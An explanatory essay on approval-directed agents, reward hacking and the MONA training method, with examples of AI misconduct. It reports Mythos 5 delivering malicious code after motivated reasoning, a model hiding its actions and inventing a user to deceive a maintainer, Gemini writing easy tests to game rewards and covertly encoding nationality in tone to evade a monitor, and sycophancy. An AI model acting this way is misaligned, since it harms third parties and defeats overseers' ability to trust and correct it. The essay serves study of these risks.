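Some of the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated were plainly invalid. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant might also have written them. Every argument that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", probably directed towards completing the task.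 They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they lack information about how the models were trained.

They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer. When models held back, some mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and two others mainly cited practical obstacles. A model that stops because of an obstacle may go ahead when the obstacle is gone, so a low rate of attacks does not by itself show that predicted disapproval guides the model's behaviour.

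Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models did not recognise as tests. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. All the experiments involved cybersecurity tasks, so the gap between judgement and action may differ in other kinds of task.

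Designers could enforce the connection with ordinary software that separately asks a model about each risky action and blocks the action if the model predicts an objection. This check would probably have stopped most of the attacks in the replays with many additions, because the models usually answered correctly when asked. It would have been less reliable with the original summary, when Mythos 5 often said the maintainer was simulated.

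Mythos 5 also gave that wrong answer more often as it got further into the task, although the evidence did not support it. A model that had not worked on the task might therefore be a better judge, provided that it did not simply accept the first model's account. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify what it did.

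## Whether learned approval stays reliable when an agent optimises for it

An approval-directed agent usually has to learn from data what its overseer approves of, so its model of approval can go wrong in the same ways as a learned utility function. If the agent searches hard for the action with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find actions the model has overrated.

An agent can also gain approval by influencing the person who gives it. A travel assistant can earn a good rating by finding a good ticket, but also by hiding that the cheap ticket requires a passport scan, or by persuading the traveller that sending scans is harmless. Whether it has a reason to hide or persuade in this way depends largely on when the traveller judges its actions and what they know at the time.

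### Predicting approval and training on it

Christiano's original agent chooses actions by their predicted ratings, but developers of language models more often use approval as a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that Field credits to Christiano, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. This training reinforces whatever led to a high rating, including anything that misled the rater.

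The two uses of approval can overlap. Christiano's 2014 essay describes an agent that learns about approval only from examples. The overseer sometimes records a rating for an action, perhaps long afterwards, and the agent takes the action for which it predicts the highest rating. Christiano points out that although the agent does not aim to change those ratings, its behaviour affects what the overseer says later, so its predictions depend on what it expects to do. If the travel assistant expected to mislead the traveller about ticket B, it could therefore predict a high rating for B and buy it. Christiano thought this version promising but would not have wanted to use it when the stakes were high.

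Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking is earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on that reasoning. A program that spins in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game is hacking its reward, though it has no concept of a reward. A language model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could fake its test results but holds back because a grader would probably notice.

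An approval-directed agent is close to a reward-seeker by design, because it chooses actions according to how someone would rate them. Its good behaviour therefore depends on the ratings being right. If an assistant aims for the traveller's actual ratings, and refrains from sending the scan only because the traveller would find out, it will send the scan when the traveller wouldn't find out.

### Judging a plan before carrying it out

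In 2018 the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave a reason to expect that an approval-directed agent would not manipulate its overseer. Byrnes restates the argument, which begins with a simpler problem called wireheading. An agent that tries to make its utility function output a high number can succeed by rewriting the function. Designers can avoid this by having the agent score every plan with its current function. A plan to rewrite the function usually scores badly because it achieves little of what the current function values.

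Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, the score comes from a person, and the agent can raise it by deceiving or manipulating them. Demski suggests a similar solution, in which the agent scores each plan by the overseer's present judgement. Most people would strongly disapprove of a plan to brainwash them, even if they would praise it once it had worked.

Suppose the traveller would never find out that the assistant had sent their passport scan to a reseller. The table compares the average ratings the traveller would give three plans.

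| Plan | Rating after the trip | Rating of the plan now |
|---|---|---|
| Buy ticket A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Buy ticket B and mention the scan | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Buy ticket B and hide the scan | 1 | 0 |

An assistant that tries to get a high rating after the trip hides the scan, because the traveller will notice only the low price, while one that follows the traveller's current judgement buys ticket A.

This works only if the traveller judges an honest description of the plan. If the description said "buy ticket B and send a short confirmation", without explaining what the confirmation would leave out, the traveller might rate it 1. Under this argument, the agent has no reason to change the overseer's mind later, but the overseer still has to understand the plan when rating it.

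### The stand-in for the overseer

No person could judge plans as fast as a capable agent would produce them. Byrnes notes that even a person going about their day considers several plans a second, and he expects useful AI systems to need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans might also exist only in the agent's internal representation of the world, which people may be unable to read. The agent would therefore have to consult a learned model of the overseer's approval instead of the overseer.

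The stand-in's judgement can then differ from that of the person it represents. The traveller would object to a plan that hid the scan, but the stand-in might approve it, having learned only that travellers like short confirmations. The assistant would not have changed the traveller's judgement, because it never consulted the traveller. Like the fraudulent tickets, such errors could be extremely rare and still affect which plan an agent chose if it considered a trillion of them.

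A proxy that copied the overseer's judgement perfectly would have the same gaps in knowledge as the overseer. An overseer who judges only results can reward a useful discovery without understanding how the agent made it. But if the agent uses the proxy to guide its thinking, the proxy has to rate the ideas that might lead to the discovery. An accurate proxy has no basis for rating an idea that no human understands, such as the nanotechnology concept in Byrnes's example. If it rates all such ideas low, the agent becomes much less useful, and if it rates them high, the agent can act where nobody can check it.

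A reader of Byrnes's essay suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer can follow. The AI must have built the new concept out of others, which may be easier to understand, and the overseer could reject a concept the AI failed to explain. This would help with both difficulties, but it would limit the AI to ideas it could explain.

Byrnes's comparison with human pride has a similar weakness. Someone who wants to live up to an admired friend's standards relies on their own beliefs about those standards, which may be mistaken. Another reader asks what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. A real friend can object, but only if the person tells them what they are doing. An agent's designers would likewise have to keep checking the stand-in's judgments against the overseer's, especially on the plans the stand-in rates highest.

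### Searching for an action that fools the rater

Even perfect predictions of approval would be an unreliable guide if some descriptions could fool the overseer. One critic of Christiano's proposal imagines a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh, the overseer, exactly. The simulated Hugh reads a detailed description of each thing the agent could do and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The critic expects this search to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

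Christiano replied that the search would find such a sequence only if it compared whole sequences and Hugh rated each one as a unit. If it compared single actions, it could find only single actions that led Hugh to approve. With 100 possible actions at each of ten steps, rating one step at a time takes 1,000 ratings, while rating every possible sequence takes 10²⁰. If one description in a trillion could fool Hugh, the step-by-step search would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting one, but the full set of sequences would contain about 100 million.

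He also pointed out that the damage in this example comes from the description. The search selects a sequence for how its description affects Hugh, so carrying out the sequence need not have a bad result. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that ignores what actions do could still select a harmful one.

Christiano added that Hugh should ideally be more intelligent than the process that proposes actions, which is why Hugh has AI assistants. Christiano conceded that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if an unintelligent process proposes them. Christiano's defence therefore requires designers to limit the search as well as improve the overseer.

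### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and they cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

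Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to value an action for its immediate reward, r(s, a), and for the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, A(s, a):

value in MONA = r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Approval here is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without observing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but from the overseer's foresight instead of from the rewards at the end.

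Suppose the travel assistant first writes a summary of the available tickets and then makes a booking. The traveller rates each step.

| Summary | Rating of the summary | Rating of the later booking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the scan | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Leaves the scan out | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours leaving the scan out because the total is higher. MONA trains the summary on its own rating, so it favours mentioning the scan. This works as long as the traveller finds the shorter summary slightly less useful, even if they don't realise that it is deceptive. But if they liked its brevity and rated it 0.95, MONA would also favour leaving the scan out.

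Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show which variables affect which. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action. In ordinary training, each action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and all later rewards count towards the choice. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the task.

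Under MONA, the agent optimises only the reward and approval for its current action. The action cannot affect either of them through a later state, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or ratings. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater think the action will turn out well.

The theorem concerns what training encourages, and Farquhar and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a hack by accident because that step happened to earn approval. Something other than reinforcement learning might also have given the model a tendency to hack rewards. Farquhar and colleagues regard an accidental hack as much less dangerous than one found by search during training.

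MONA can produce an agent that is better than its teacher. Suppose approval measures how well an expert would do if they took over after the agent's action. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert.

However, the agent will rarely learn a strategy whose purpose no overseer can see. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move with difficulty, if at all. In Go, missing such moves would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or harmful, and overseers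 may not be able to tell which.

### MONA in the laboratory

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem described in words, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote the solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

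One problem asked for a program that returns True if at least two sides of a triangle are equal and False otherwise. Ten tests that all use triangles with equal sides can be valid and correct, but a program that always returns True will pass them.

The score for the tests counted one-tenth as much as the score for the solution. Suppose that the model's program would pass seven out of ten thorough tests, or all ten easy ones, and that both sets of tests get full marks. Ignoring some small penalties, the total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the easy ones, so ordinary training encourages easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.1, which is the same in both cases, so it does not encourage easy tests, though it does not penalise them either.

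Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the model had not written. Models trained by either method tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected how it explored.

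In a second experiment, Gemini rewrote a made-up loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

Ordinary training taught the model to pass on an applicant's nationality covertly through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. With MONA, the model scored about as high as was possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

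The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its wording. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third experiment used a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The task ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent was supposed to stop at one box, but it could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution took 10 steps and the hack took 30, the agent would earn 0.9 from the intended solution and 1.7 from the hack.

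*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from data that the MONA researchers released. The agents in those results used neural networks trained with PPO, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues first tried in Minecraft.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended | Failed at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
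| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Approval was exact in that the researchers calculated it from a policy they knew performed the task properly. An overseer of a real system would have no such policy.

### Noisy approval

Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval in the grid. As the errors grew, an agent trained on one step at a time behaved as intended less consistently. The agent then had to count several future rewards before the approval to do the task well. This longer horizon was unnecessary when the approval was perfect, and looking too far ahead brought back the hack. Even when the errors were large, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

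The researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the hack looked like. Designers who could not recognise a hack would have trouble telling when the horizon was too long. The errors were also random, whereas a learned model of approval is likely to make systematic errors that an agent can learn to exploit, such as always overrating a confident tone.

### Approval that depends on results

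Trying to improve approval by showing the overseer what an action leads to can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the quality of its decision served as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the fixed copy responded to tone. This happened even though training still covered only one step at a time.

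They therefore advise basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand. The table lists the methods they describe for producing this approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer produces approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans that the overseer could not complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
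| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
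| Uses what happens in the real world | The incentives are the same as in ordinary training |

The middle of the range matters most for plans to strengthen an overseer with AI assistants. An assistant that forecasts rewards accurately could make the overseer's approval less safe, because the assistant would rate a summary with a hidden signal highly. The overseer needs the assistant to report why it expects the reward, which again raises the problem of finding out what a more capable system knows.

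### Flattery and other hacks in one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. For example, a chatbot can earn high ratings by telling users what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, the model could also write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both cases and recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual actions.

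Some remedies for one kind of hacking can make the other worse. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and others to reduce flattery by showing overseers the simulated results of an answer. For example, a traveller would rate a cheerful recommendation of a reseller lower after seeing in the simulation that the reseller had leaked their passport. But basing approval on results also allowed the loan model to resume its hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep results out of approval and deal with flattery in other ways, partly because overseers often find one-step hacks easier to spot.

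The size of a step therefore matters, because a single step that includes researching, choosing and paying for a whole trip can contain a hack that would otherwise have taken ten steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They say it is uncertain how short the steps would have to be for a highly capable system that could do serious damage with one action.

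In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for most current systems, because the risks were still limited and MONA could reduce performance. They suggested improving monitoring first, but warned against using an untrustworthy monitor as part of the reward. An agent that loses reward when the monitor catches it may learn to avoid detection. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, similarly argues that when breaking safety rules earns more reward than obeying them, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rules as obstacles.

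### Replacing exact approval with learned approval

In March 2026, Heath began to test MONA with approval that a system had learned. He used the camera grid and trained two simple classifiers on examples of behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended solution, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The difference between them served as approval:

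approval = Pr(intended) − Pr(hack)

The best version never blocked the camera to score twice, the same result as with exact approval. But it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with exact approval. Most of its other attempts failed.

An agent that can barely push one box into a hole has little opportunity to hack by pushing in two. The absence of hacking might therefore mean that learned approval steered the agent away from it, or that the approval was too weak to teach the agent much. Heath raises both possibilities without claiming to settle the question.

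The result is especially hard to interpret because Heath's best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the agents behind the 91.5 and 99.9 per cent figures trained for about a million. With more training, Heath's agent might have learned the task properly, or it might have found a hack that the classifiers failed to recognise.

Heath ran most versions only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. The grid was four squares by four and had one obvious hack, which the designers knew about in advance and could label for the classifiers. A travel company could likewise train a classifier to recognise hidden passport scans, but only after someone had thought to look for them. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about hacks that designers do not foresee, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

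### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano now considers training on scores a central danger. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be unable to. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In his interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

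According to Field, the concern is that training rewards AI systems for high scores but does not teach them to want to help people. As the systems become more complex, they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton added that a system that gives answers people like may not be pursuing the goals those people intended.

Christiano's example was the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. To complete its task, the model needed approval from the project's human maintainer, who was not its overseer and had no part in scoring it. According to Field, the model tried to hide what it had done and invented a user of the software to persuade the maintainer that its malicious request was reasonable.
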